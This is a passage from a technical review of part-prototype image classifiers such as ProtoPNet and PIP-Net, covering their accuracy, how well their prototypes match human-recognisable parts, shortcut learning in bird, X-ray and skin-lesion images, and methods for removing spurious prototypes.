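*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to DINOv2, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data for general use) that learned from unlabelled images. DINOv2 stays frozen. DisParQ compares DINOv2's patch vectors with 1,024 prototypes, selects up to 16 for the image and assigns each location to exactly one of them. For each selected prototype, it also stores a code that records how this instance differs from the prototype, for example in the type of wheel. A small transformer decoder then rebuilds DINOv2's summary of the image from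 the selected prototypes, their locations and the codes. Only the final linear classifier, which takes the rebuilt summary as input, uses class labels.

On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this classifier scored 83.2%, against 83.4% for one that uses DINOv2's own summary. Removing the codes lowered accuracy by 12.2 points, which means much of the accuracy depends on details that the concept alone does not show. Everything the decoder receives about the image passes through the description, so an auditor has a full list of inputs, but nobody can check by hand how the decoder combines them. Pardyl and colleagues measure a concept's importance by deleting it, running the decoder again and recording how far the logit of the predicted class falls. The four most important concepts accounted for between 56% and 100% of these falls.

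### What the prototypes cost now

The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. The ProtoPool row comes from Ma and colleagues, and the other rows come from the papers that introduced each model. ProtoQuant's prototype counts on ImageNet follow from its rule of thumb, ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Backbone | Prototype model | Accuracy | Plain model | Prototypes |
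|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | DenseNet-161 | ProtoPool (2022) | 80.3 | 82.2 | 202 |
| Birds | DenseNet-161 | AMP | 87.8 | 84.5 | up to 2,000 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | OPAL | 85.6 | 84.2 | 1,000 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ProtoQuant | 87.8 | 88.4 | 3,000 |
| Birds | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ProtoQuant, cut and retrained | 86.1 | 88.4 | 1,498 |
| Birds | DINOv2, frozen | DisParQ | 89.4 | 90.4 | 1,024 |
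| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Tiny | OPAL | 76.1 | 76.7 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ProtoQuant | 77.9 | 80.9 | about 10,000 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | ProtoQuant | 80.1 | 80.7 | about 10,000 |
| ImageNet | DINOv2, frozen | DisParQ | 83.2 | 83.4 | 1,024 |

The rows in which prototypes beat the plain model may overstate the benefit of prototypes. The plain ConvNeXt-Tiny in the OPAL paper scored 84.2% on the birds, but Janusz and colleagues report 88.4% for the same backbone, which is higher than OPAL's own score. Carretero and colleagues' plain networks also got worse as they got bigger, falling on cars from 87.8% for ConvNeXt-Tiny to 82.1% for the larger ConvNeXt-Base. This suggests that the training settings did not suit the plain networks. The same paper's tests also indicate that the fixed class targets alone, without the softmax or the step that ties each prototype to one location, produced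 about four-fifths of OPAL's average gain on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so a developer who cared only about accuracy could use just the targets.

AMP beat a standard classifier by 3.3 points. Jia and colleagues also tested PMG, a black box designed for telling similar species apart, and it reached 88.5% on the same backbone, slightly more than AMP. The ProtoQuant and DisParQ comparisons are more convincing because their plain baselines are strong, and there the prototypes lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 3 points. Elhadri and colleagues listed uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people choose black boxes over part-prototype models. The results of 2026 show that this judgement is largely out of date for standard image benchmarks.

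### Scoring prototypes against labelled parts

High accuracy doesn't show that a model's prototypes are good. When Carretero and colleagues removed OPAL's softmax and its one-location rule together, accuracy on the birds fell by only 0.6 points, but two measures of prototype quality, consistency and stability, each fell by more than ten. Consistency measures whether a prototype lands on the same body part in different test images of its class, and stability measures whether it stays on that part with random noise added to the image. A third common measure, purity, is the share of a prototype's ten most similar patches that show the same part.

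All three require part labels on every image. The bird dataset, CUB-200-2011, marks 15 points on each bird. It is the only one of the five datasets in the OPAL study with such labels, so most evidence about prototype quality concerns birds. Jia and colleagues also report consistency and stability for Stanford Cars, although Carretero and colleagues list it as having no part labels. The evidence is starting to extend beyond birds with PartImageNet, which outlines 40 kinds of part on a range of objects and animals. Pardyl and colleagues use it alongside CUB-200-2011.

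Even on the bird images, scores aren't comparable across papers. Carretero and colleagues give ProtoPNet 28.3 for consistency and 56.7 for stability, while Jia and colleagues give it 56.0 and 42.0. Purity depends heavily on how finely the network divides the image. PIP-Net, a 2023 model that learns prototypes by matching altered copies of the same picture, scored 0.93 on a 28 by 28 grid. When Janusz and colleagues retrained it on a 7 by 7 grid, adjusting only the last stage of the backbone, it scored 0.34, below ProtoPNet's 0.46.

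Names such as "consistency" can also mislead. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, a guide to testing these models, Nauta and Seifert (2023) use the term to mean that a model gives the same explanations when retrained from a different random start. For data without part labels, they suggest asking people to spot an intruder among a prototype's patches. Even with part labels, the scores don't show whether a match is based on colour, shape or texture.

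## When the model's similarity is not human similarity

A reader of a ProtoPNet explanation assumes that a person would also find the two displayed patches similar, that the box on the photograph marks the region that produced the score, and that the displayed prototypes are enough to identify the species. Any of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold, and fixing one usually does not affect the others.

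### Matches that no person would make

Chen and colleagues wrote that the patches nearest to a prototype generally "bear the same semantic concept". In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues at ETH Zurich set a stricter standard, arguing that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and vice versa. They tested each direction with one experiment on the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs.

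The "Head on Stomach" experiment starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A search procedure then adds faint noise $\delta$ to the photograph $x$ to move the match elsewhere. With $g_{ij}$ as the prototype's similarity at grid cell $(i,j)$, $S$ as the original cells and $S'$ as the new ones, the search maximises

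$$\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S'} g_{ij}(x+\delta)\;-\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_{ij}(x+\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

Each pixel value may change by at most about 3% of its range, too little for people to notice. In one published example, after such a change, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach, which scored higher than the head had before. The network still named the right species.

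Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs, trying to move the five strongest prototypes in each. They moved at least one in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93% with ResNet-34. The success rate for individual prototypes could be lower.

So a short distance in latent space does not guarantee a visible resemblance. The experiment is weak evidence about everyday explanations, because such noise doesn't arise by accident and ordinary classifiers are vulnerable to it too. It matters more in an audit if the party supplying the images has something to hide, because that party could change the explanation without changing the answer. Adversarial training, which adds crafted noise to the training images, cut the success rates to 34% and 27%, but it also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%, a loss few developers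 would accept.

The JPEG experiment involves no attacker. JPEG is a common image format that saves space by discarding detail. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training photographs to 20% quality, as might happen if a dataset combined two sources. They tested the network on photographs compressed in the same way and on the originals. In a follow-up, they compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species. The table gives accuracy in percent.

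| Backbone | Half the species compressed in training: matching test images | Same network: original test images | Random compression in training: matching test images | Same network: original test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 74.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 74.6 | 76.3 |

The two test sets differ only in the photographs of the compressed species, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from those photographs. If they make up about half of each set, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The networks had learned to treat compression as a sign of certain species.

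The explanations did not reveal this. The matches on compressed photographs looked reasonable, but the same prototypes scored far lower on the uncompressed versions, and other prototypes often replaced them as the top matches. Two images that a person can barely tell apart may therefore be far apart in latent space. Compression also affects the whole image, so it can't be marked with a box. An irrelevant object is easier to deal with when a prototype shows it accurately, because a person can see it.

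Random compression nearly closed the gap while keeping accuracy on original photographs within two points of that of ordinary ProtoPNets. But this remedy works only for an artefact that the developer already suspects. Hoffmann and colleagues expect, but did not test, similar trouble from noise in MRI and ultrasound images, where people are also worse at noticing an odd match.

A prototype can even look right but represent something else to the classifier, so a convincing picture doesn't prove how the classifier uses it. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) extends Li's digit network to several layers of prototypes. In one of its experiments, a network classifies accurately and produces pictures of a 0, but its internal workings correspond more closely to a 1.

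### Naming the property behind a match

One reply is to keep the network and say what its matches rest on. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, altered one property of a photograph at a time and measured how far a prototype's similarity score fell. They shifted the hue, reduced the saturation or contrast, warped shapes along a sine wave, and smoothed away texture. If $g_{j,k}$ is the score of prototype $j$ on image $k$ and $\hat g_{i,j,k}$ the score at the same patch after change $i$, the importance of that property for the prototype in general is

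$$\phi_{i,j}=\frac{\sum_k g_{j,k}\,\big(g_{j,k}-\hat g_{i,j,k}\big)}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}$$

The sum runs over the training images. Weighting by $g_{j,k}$ keeps images without the prototype from diluting the result, since changing them would hardly affect the score.

In one example, ProtoPNet matched a green patch from a spotted catbird to a patch of a different colour on another species. The test showed that the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, which fits the catbird's dotted pattern. Hue hardly mattered, although a person might have assumed that the prototype stood for green plumage. For a white pelican, the match depended on the hue and shape of the beak.

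This method makes a strange match easier to understand but doesn't stop the network from making it. It also covers only the five properties that Nauta and colleagues chose. A sixth test, for compression, would probably have exposed the JPEG shortcut, but only if someone had thought to include it.

*LucidPPN* (2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch receives the photograph in greyscale and represents shape and texture, while a second branch represents colour. The network multiplies the corresponding outputs of the two branches at each location, keeps the highest product for each prototype, and averages these values into a logit. A user can therefore see how well the colour matched separately from how well the shape and texture matched. This separation doesn't depend on a later test, because the first branch never receives colour. Training also uses outlines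 of object parts from another model, PDiscoNet, to keep each prototype on one part.

Elhadri and colleagues object that shape and texture remain unexplained. The greyscale branch could presumably still learn compression artefacts, which remain when colour is removed. Elhadri and colleagues also call the gap between human and model similarity an unresolved challenge. A later study measured this gap with human ratings.

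### The box and the region behind the score

Even a sensible match may depend on pixels outside its box. In a convolutional network, each number in a layer depends on a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3. Two such layers give a 5 by 5 window on the input, and each pooling step that halves the map doubles how fast the window grows afterwards. A vector's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can affect it. For a central cell of VGG-16's 7 by 7 grid, this works out to a square 212 pixels wide, on a photograph 224 pixels wide. Its area is about 44 times that of the 32 by 32 cell to which ProtoPNet assigns the vector. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that ProtoPNet's code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

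*Keep the Faith*, by Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, proves with a counterexample that a cell's position in the feature map need not match the position of the pixels that influenced it. The input is a 3 by 3 image with a single lit pixel in the top left corner. Two layers each shift the signal down and to the right, and the second also shrinks the map to 2 by 2. The output's only lit cell is at the bottom right. Stretching this map over the image, as ProtoPNet does, highlights the bottom right corner, although only the top left pixel had any effect. Max pooling adds another error because it keeps only the highest similarity, so some highlighted areas may contribute nothing to the prediction, as *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) notes.

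The counterexample is contrived, and a trained network may behave better. Sacha, Jura and colleagues measured how much the problem matters in practice in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). For each bird photograph in the test set, they took the strongest prototype, drew its box, and searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on pixels inside the box, no such change could lower it.

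They also trained networks to avoid the fault. The network processed each training photograph twice, the second time with everything outside one prototype's box blanked out, and was penalised if the two similarity maps differed. As a further measure, they covered random rectangles in half the training images with grey or noise. The table shows the original networks and the best corrected version of each, all with a ResNet-34 backbone. "Box shift" is the area covered by only one of the old and new boxes, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes cover.

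| Model | Training | Box shift | Fall in prototype's score (%) | Accuracy before changes | Accuracy after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | original | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPNet | corrected | 8.5 | 1.7 | 76.5 | 74.0 |
| TesNet | original | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| TesNet | corrected | 9.0 | 0.1 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | original | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoPool | corrected | 30.0 | 8.4 | 81.2 | 77.4 |
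| ProtoTree | original | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| ProtoTree | corrected | 20.7 | 1.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 |

The receptive field seems to be part of the cause. An uncorrected ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0% with VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field. Removing TesNet's special training penalties made little difference, so its resistance appears to come from its similarity function, which projects patch vectors onto prototypes instead of measuring distances.

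Of all the repairs, this one offers the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the random rectangles alone cut the drop in ProtoPNet's score to 5.0% and raised its accuracy to 78.6%. The two-pass penalty lengthens training by about 40%. It barely helped ProtoPool, however. The benchmark also relies on crafted changes, so a network could score well partly because it resists noise in general. Even a network that uses only the pixels inside the box can still match a head to a stomach.

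### Tracing the score back to pixels

*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) instead leaves the network unchanged and replaces the heat map with one computed by Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). PRP assigns a prototype's entire similarity score to the winning grid cell, then divides it among the numbers in that cell's vector, giving more to those closest to the corresponding numbers in the prototype. It then works backwards through the backbone, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much each contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

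One of their examples is a photograph of a horse with a photographer's watermark in the corner. ProtoPNet's map covered the text and the grass around it, so a reader couldn't tell which had mattered. PRP put most of the weight on the text. Xu-Darme and colleagues also found the opposite error in a ProtoTree explanation, where the boxes suggested the model was comparing only tree branches when it was also using the bird. They deleted up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels a map ranked highest, and found that PRP picked out influential pixels better than the stretched maps did.

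An attempt to correct a model can fail if its prototype maps are vague. Gautam and colleagues put a yellow square on every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised all the test stop signs with the square but fewer than 7% of those without it. None of the maps for the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to touch it. Deleting those two prototypes seemed to remove the model's reliance on the square, as accuracy on signs with it fell to 21.6%. But accuracy rose to 88.8% after the last layer was retrained, because the remaining prototypes carried the same information. In a second network, trained with the square on half the stop signs, the PRP maps showed all ten prototypes responding to it to some degree.

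Wolf and colleagues' method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a result among its contributors that comes from game theory. If $P$ is the set of pixels and $v(S)$ is the prototype's distance when only the pixels in $S$ are visible, pixel $i$ receives

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

This is the average effect of revealing the pixel, over every order in which the pixels could appear. The contributions add up exactly to the change in distance when the full image replaces a blank one. Computing them exactly is infeasible for a photograph, so ProtoPFaith approximates them by passing averages and variances through the network. It also removes the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score, so the logits depend linearly on the distances.

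Wolf and colleagues compared the maps by taking the training image behind each prototype, where the distance to the prototype is zero, and removing the pixels that each map ranked highest. On the bird images, the average distance grew by 3.7 with ProtoPFaith's ranking and by 0.0004 with ProtoPNet's. The test favours a method that scores single pixels, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of several thousand times.

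The new maps also undermine the idea that a prototype represents a single part. They indicate that a prototype draws on most of the image, typically the bird's head and body and much of the background. Wolf and colleagues admit that their maps are harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet's box was easier to read because it left out most of what the score depends on.

PRP and ProtoPFaith are post-hoc methods, the kind of explanation that prototype networks were meant to make unnecessary. They have less to explain than a method applied to a whole black box, because the sum of the similarity scores remains exact and only the individual scores need explaining. But an auditor who relies on them has to trust a second method as well as the model.

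### When the displayed prototypes don't settle the answer

Even if every match looked right and every box were accurate, the displayed prototypes could still be compatible with another answer, as in the royal penguin example from Soria and colleagues. Their complete lists, which they call abductive latent explanations, come with a proof that no other answer is possible.

The proof works on the last layer. Let $a_j$ be the score of prototype $j$, $w_{jk}$ its weight for class $k$ and $b_k$ a constant for that class. The lead of a rival class $k$ over the predicted class $c$ is

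$$h_k-h_c=\sum_j (w_{jk}-w_{jc})\,a_j+(b_k-b_c)$$

Because the formula is linear, the worst case for each rival is easy to find. Each unlisted prototype that favours the rival gets the lowest listed score, which is the highest it can have, and every other unlisted prototype gets zero. If $c$ still wins against every rival in that rival's worst case, every image that fits the list must receive the answer $c$. The check needs only arithmetic, whereas comparable proofs about pixels quickly become infeasible to compute.

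ProtoPNet's explanations usually show about ten prototypes. The table compares that number with the average length of a complete list. Each network's size is based on its initial ten prototypes per class.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Average needed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 8.8 |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 100 | 41.4 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1,000 | 896.6 |
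| Pets | 370 | 77.7 |
| Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 239.3 |

The red-bellied woodpecker example in Chen and colleagues' paper shows why the lists grow so long. The woodpecker's logit was 32.7. A rival species with ten unlisted prototypes, each with a weight of about 1.1, could reach 33 if each prototype scored 3. The list must therefore include at least every prototype, from any species, that scores 3 or higher.

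Known distances between prototypes can shorten the list. If a patch $z$ lies at a known distance from prototype $p_j$, the triangle inequality limits its distance to any other prototype $p_i$:

$$|d(z,p_j)-d(p_j,p_i)|\le d(z,p_i)\le d(z,p_j)+d(p_j,p_i)$$

On CIFAR-10, where the grid has only one cell, this shortened the average list for a correct answer from 36.9 prototypes to 6.6 pairs of a patch and a prototype, which is short enough for a person to read. On the handwritten digits, with a 4 by 4 grid, the average fell from 8.8 prototypes to 6.2 pairs. But on the flowers, pets, cars and birds, the method needed more pairs than the plain list needed prototypes, and for misclassified birds it needed all 98,000 pairs.

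The guarantee covers only what the last layer does with the similarity scores, not how the network computes them. A complete list for one of the JPEG-trained networks would be just as valid, even though compression would not appear in it. Soria and colleagues suggest that training the prototypes of different classes to lie further apart could produce shorter lists.

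## Spurious prototypes: finding and removing a shortcut in skin-lesion images

The ISIC public collection of skin-lesion photographs contains a shortcut that is a visible object, which should make it easier to catch than JPEG compression. About half of the photographs of benign lesions also show an elliptical coloured chart for colour calibration, while none of the photographs of malignant lesions do. A classifier can therefore score well by treating the chart as a sign that the lesion is harmless. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, trained a prototype model on these photographs, identified the prototypes that responded to charts and switched them off. They knew about the charts before they started, an advantage that an auditor often lacks.

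### How PIP-Net turns patches into a scoring sheet

ProtoPNet's training pulls images of one class towards the same prototypes. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with a toy dataset in which children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A model could learn a single "happy" prototype for both suns and dogs, which people would not call similar. PIP-Net therefore learns its first prototypes without class labels.

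Its backbone turns a photograph into a grid of vectors. In the skin-lesion model the grid is 13 by 13 and each vector has 768 numbers, one for each possible prototype. As in OPAL, these numbers pass through a softmax and sum to one. The first stage of training takes two altered copies of a photograph, which a person would still consider similar, and compares the vectors $z'$ and $z''$ that the backbone produces for the same patch:

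$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\left(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\right)$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid. The loss is zero only if both copies assign each patch entirely to the same prototype. If both split a patch evenly between the same two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, so training pushes the values towards 0 or 1. A network could reach zero loss by assigning every patch in every image to one prototype. A second loss prevents this by penalising any prototype that appears nowhere in a batch of images.

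The highest value of prototype $d$ anywhere on the grid is its presence score $p_d$. The second stage brings in the class labels, learns a weight $\omega_{d,k}\ge 0$ from each prototype to each class $k$, and continues to adjust the prototypes. The score of a class is

$$o_k=\sum_d p_d\,\omega_{d,k}$$

During training, the network passes $\log(o_k^2+1)$ to the final softmax instead of $o_k$. This reduces the benefit of large weights, and most weights end up at exactly zero. In the finished model, a prototype can add to a class's score but never subtract from it. If the model finds no relevant prototype, every score stays near zero and it abstains.

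Researchers have reported conflicting results on how reliably PIP-Net abstains on unfamiliar images. Nauta and colleagues found that a PIP-Net trained on pets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, accepted only 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) could not reproduce such results with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. Their models accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

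### Switching off the colour charts

The skin-lesion model classified 94.1% of 3,097 test photographs correctly. It used 119 prototypes, of which about 14 appeared in an average photograph. To find the prototypes that responded to charts, Nauta and colleagues used existing masks that outline the charts. They counted a prototype as chart-related if at least 20% of the image patches where it appeared overlapped a chart. They found 43 such prototypes, more than a third of the total.

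They then pasted charts into photographs of malignant lesions to see whether the model relied on the charts. The share it recognised as malignant fell from 67.0% to 9.1%. Finally, they set the weights of the chart-related prototypes to zero, without retraining. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly.

| Test photographs | Original model | Chart prototypes switched off |
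|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Malignant | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, chart pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Benign, with chart | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without chart | 95.6 | 93.8 |

For example, the original model gave one malignant lesion with a pasted chart 271.7 points for benign and 48.1 for malignant. Turning off the chart prototypes reduced the benign score to 0.2 and left the malignant score at 48.1.

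The ordinary test set could not have revealed this danger, because none of its malignant photographs contain a chart. The correction changed little on that set, where the model caught about eight more of the 361 malignant lesions and raised about 27 more false alarms. It still missed 111 malignant lesions, so removing the shortcut did not make it a good detector of skin cancer.

Pasting in a chart still lowered the corrected model's accuracy on malignant lesions by 3.6 points, or about 13 lesions. The corrected model was also more accurate on benign lesions with a chart (99.9%) than without one (93.8%). The lesions photographed with charts may be easier to classify, or their photographs may also differ in lighting or equipment, and the remaining prototypes could be responding to that difference.

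### Why projection would not have kept the charts out

PIP-Net has no projection step because it has no explicit prototype vectors to project, as *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) explains. Adding a projection step would not have helped, because a chart, like any background, is part of a real training photograph. ProtoPNet does use projection, yet it learned prototypes for tree branches and sky in the bird experiments in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022). Projection identifies the photograph a patch came from, but someone who knows the task still has to judge whether the patch is relevant.

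### Correcting a model through feedback

Setting a weight to zero corrects a finished model, but further training can bring the shortcut back. ProtoPDebug, the method of Bontempelli and colleagues, tries to prevent this. A user looks at each prototype on the training images that match it best and flags any prototype that rests on something irrelevant. The program cuts out the matching region and adds it to a set $F_y$ of forbidden examples for class $y$. It then trains the network further with an extra cost:

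$$\ell_{\mathrm{for}}=\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\ \max_{p\in P^y,\ f\in F_y}\mathrm{act}(p,f)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P^y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $\mathrm{act}$ is ProtoPNet's similarity score. The loss is high when any prototype of a class resembles something forbidden for that class. A corresponding loss encourages the network to keep prototypes the user has approved.

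Bontempelli and colleagues first put coloured squares on the training photographs of three of five bird species. After a user flagged one example of each square, ProtoPDebug performed as well on clean test photographs as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. An earlier method, IAIA-BL, did not match that performance even with a mask of the relevant pixels for every training image.

Images with natural backgrounds needed more than one round of corrections. When the user forbade tree branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain instead. After two rounds, the user accepted every prototype. The average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found and runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise COVID-19 in images from other collections than the training data, it rose from 0.26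 to 0.54, a large gain, but the corrected model would still be a poor diagnostic tool.

Another method, R3, learns from ratings instead of individual flags. People rate the quality of a sample of prototypes, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. R3 uses the predictions to adjust or replace ProtoPNet's prototypes, then retrains the network. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) reports that accuracy and interpretability improved, but that several highly rated prototypes still converged on the same part of an image. A more basic problem is that raters may penalise a useful feature, such as texture or contrast, because it looks odd to them.

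Some prototypes mix a shortcut with something else. In a PIP-Net trained on ankle X-rays, one prototype for fractures responded mainly to casts and splints, which appear only in follow-up images, but also to soft tissue in a few images. Deleting such a prototype removes both. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a program that splits the prototype instead. It copies the prototype and its weights, and the user sorts some of the prototype's patches into two groups. Training then adjusts only the two copies, so that each responds to one group. To save the user from inspecting hundreds of prototypes, the program looks for those whose patches form separate clusters in latent space. Michalski and colleagues report that splitting made prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy. They tested it on birds, cars, pets and synthetic birds,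 but not on medical shortcuts, where it might also work.

### Choosing among equally accurate models

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid retraining the network after each complaint. They keep the backbone and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet fixed and describe all the last layers that would work nearly as well. If $w^*$ is the best set of weights, $\ell$ the training loss and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives at $w^*$, the acceptable weights $w$ are approximately those for which

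$$(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\le 2\big(\theta-\ell(w^*)\big)$$

The limit $\theta$ is usually 10% above the lowest loss. The weights that meet this limit fill an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an oval. To remove prototype $j$, the program, Proto-RSet, keeps only the slice where $w_j=0$. If the slice is empty, Proto-RSet reports that no sufficiently accurate model can exclude that prototype. Otherwise it finds new weights within seconds. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

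Donnelly and colleagues also tried this on skin lesions, using a different collection with seven types of lesion. They judged that ten of the model's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present the refusal as a safeguard against unreasonable requests, but it could equally protect a shortcut. The program measures the loss on the training data, where a shortcut works, so the more a model depends on the shortcut, the more likely the program is to refuse to remove it. A drop in accuracy on test images from the same collection doesn't show whether the tenth prototype was a useful feature or a shortcut that works throughout the collection. A test like the one with pasted charts could distinguish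 between the two.

### How easily people find a shortcut

Bontempelli and colleagues assume that a sufficiently expert and motivated user can easily spot a spurious prototype. The skin-lesion study does not test this, because the researchers knew what to look for and had masks to find it. The researchers suggest that a person could have picked out the chart prototypes by hand from a set of only 119, which seems plausible.

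Donnelly and colleagues tested lay people with a very obvious shortcut. They put a coloured square on every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a ProtoPNet with 1,509 prototypes. They counted 27 prototypes that clearly showed only a square. They told participants to remove such prototypes and offered a bonus for finding every error within 30 minutes. Of the 51 people who finished, four earned the bonus. The researchers rejected 20 submissions because the participants had found at most two of the 27 or had removed more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square. Some of these people may not have tried hard, but auditors can also be tired or short of time.

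On average, the other 31 participants took 34 minutes and removed 81 prototypes each, three times as many as the 27 clear cases. One participant found all 27, but seven prototypes that lay mostly on a square remained in the model after Proto-RSet applied that person's choices. ProtoPDebug left 21 such prototypes when given the same choices.

The method of removal also affected accuracy. Setting the weights to zero lowered it by 6.4 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for Proto-RSet. ProtoPDebug raised it by 0.8 points, but its results varied widely between participants, and it took 94 minutes of computing, compared with two for Proto-RSet. The accuracy figures come from photographs without squares, so they measure the side effects of removal, not whether the model still responded to squares.

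A shortcut that looks like legitimate evidence is harder to recognise. Nauta and colleagues found one in hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital group. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards a fracture, 20 appeared only in one view. Emergency staff take this view when a patient can't move, and immobile patients are more likely to have a broken hip. After the researchers switched these prototypes off, the model gave zero points to every class for roughly half of the images with that view, so it had relied on the view alone for them. The visible prototypes did reveal a shortcut that nobody had planted, but the patches show parts of a normal X-ray, so a reviewer who didn't know how the hospital takes its images would have had little reason to object.

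Even with a trauma surgeon's help, the team could not classify every prototype. One of the two strongest fracture prototypes sits on the hip joint, although the break is often lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest it may respond to signs of arthritis or bone loss, which would be a plausible indicator of a fracture. The other sometimes marks the break and sometimes a spot below it, and they leave open whether it is a shortcut.

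### After the prototype is gone

In the stop-sign experiment by Gautam and colleagues, deleting two prototypes seemed to remove the shortcut, but retraining the last layer brought it back through the remaining prototypes. Nauta and colleagues propose retraining PIP-Net's last layer after a removal to recover accuracy. Retraining on the original skin-lesion photographs could also bring the shortcut back, because any remaining prototype that carries a trace of the charts would still help predict the label. Retraining on photographs without charts would avoid reinforcing that trace.

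Retraining a model from scratch also makes the previous inspection out of date. Three training runs of PIP-Net on the bird photographs produced similar numbers of prototypes (495 on average, with a standard deviation of six), but this doesn't show that the runs learned the same ones. ProtoPDebug's chain shows how a correction can lead to a new shortcut. Even the models in a Rashomon set, which share all their prototypes, can weight them very differently. An auditor's list of approved prototypes is therefore valid only for the model they inspected, and a developer who updates the model each month would need a new inspection each time.

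Bontempelli and colleagues warn that a malicious annotator could also use feedback to corrupt the model by forbidding good prototypes, and they recommend giving access only to trusted people. Restricting access does not help if the developer is hiding something. Baniecki and Biecek showed that someone who controls training can make a PIP-Net respond to a hidden trigger while its displayed prototypes look normal. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can still test for it without trusting the prototypes, by pasting it into test images and watching the predictions.

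## What lay people can do with prototype explanations

Donnelly and colleagues asked lay people to search a whole model for a planted fault. Most people who use a classifier only have to decide whether to rely on a single prediction, given its explanation. A good explanation should help them catch errors, but an explanation may instead only help them predict the model's output, right or wrong, or just please them. Studies since 2021 have tested each of these effects, and a good result on one has often come with a poor result on another.

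In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human tests of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) is a procedure for testing different kinds of explanation on the same tasks. They compared the two prototype models with two methods that produce heat maps. GradCAM is a post-hoc method that highlights the regions behind an ordinary network's output, and BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. They ran 19 studies of 50 people each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

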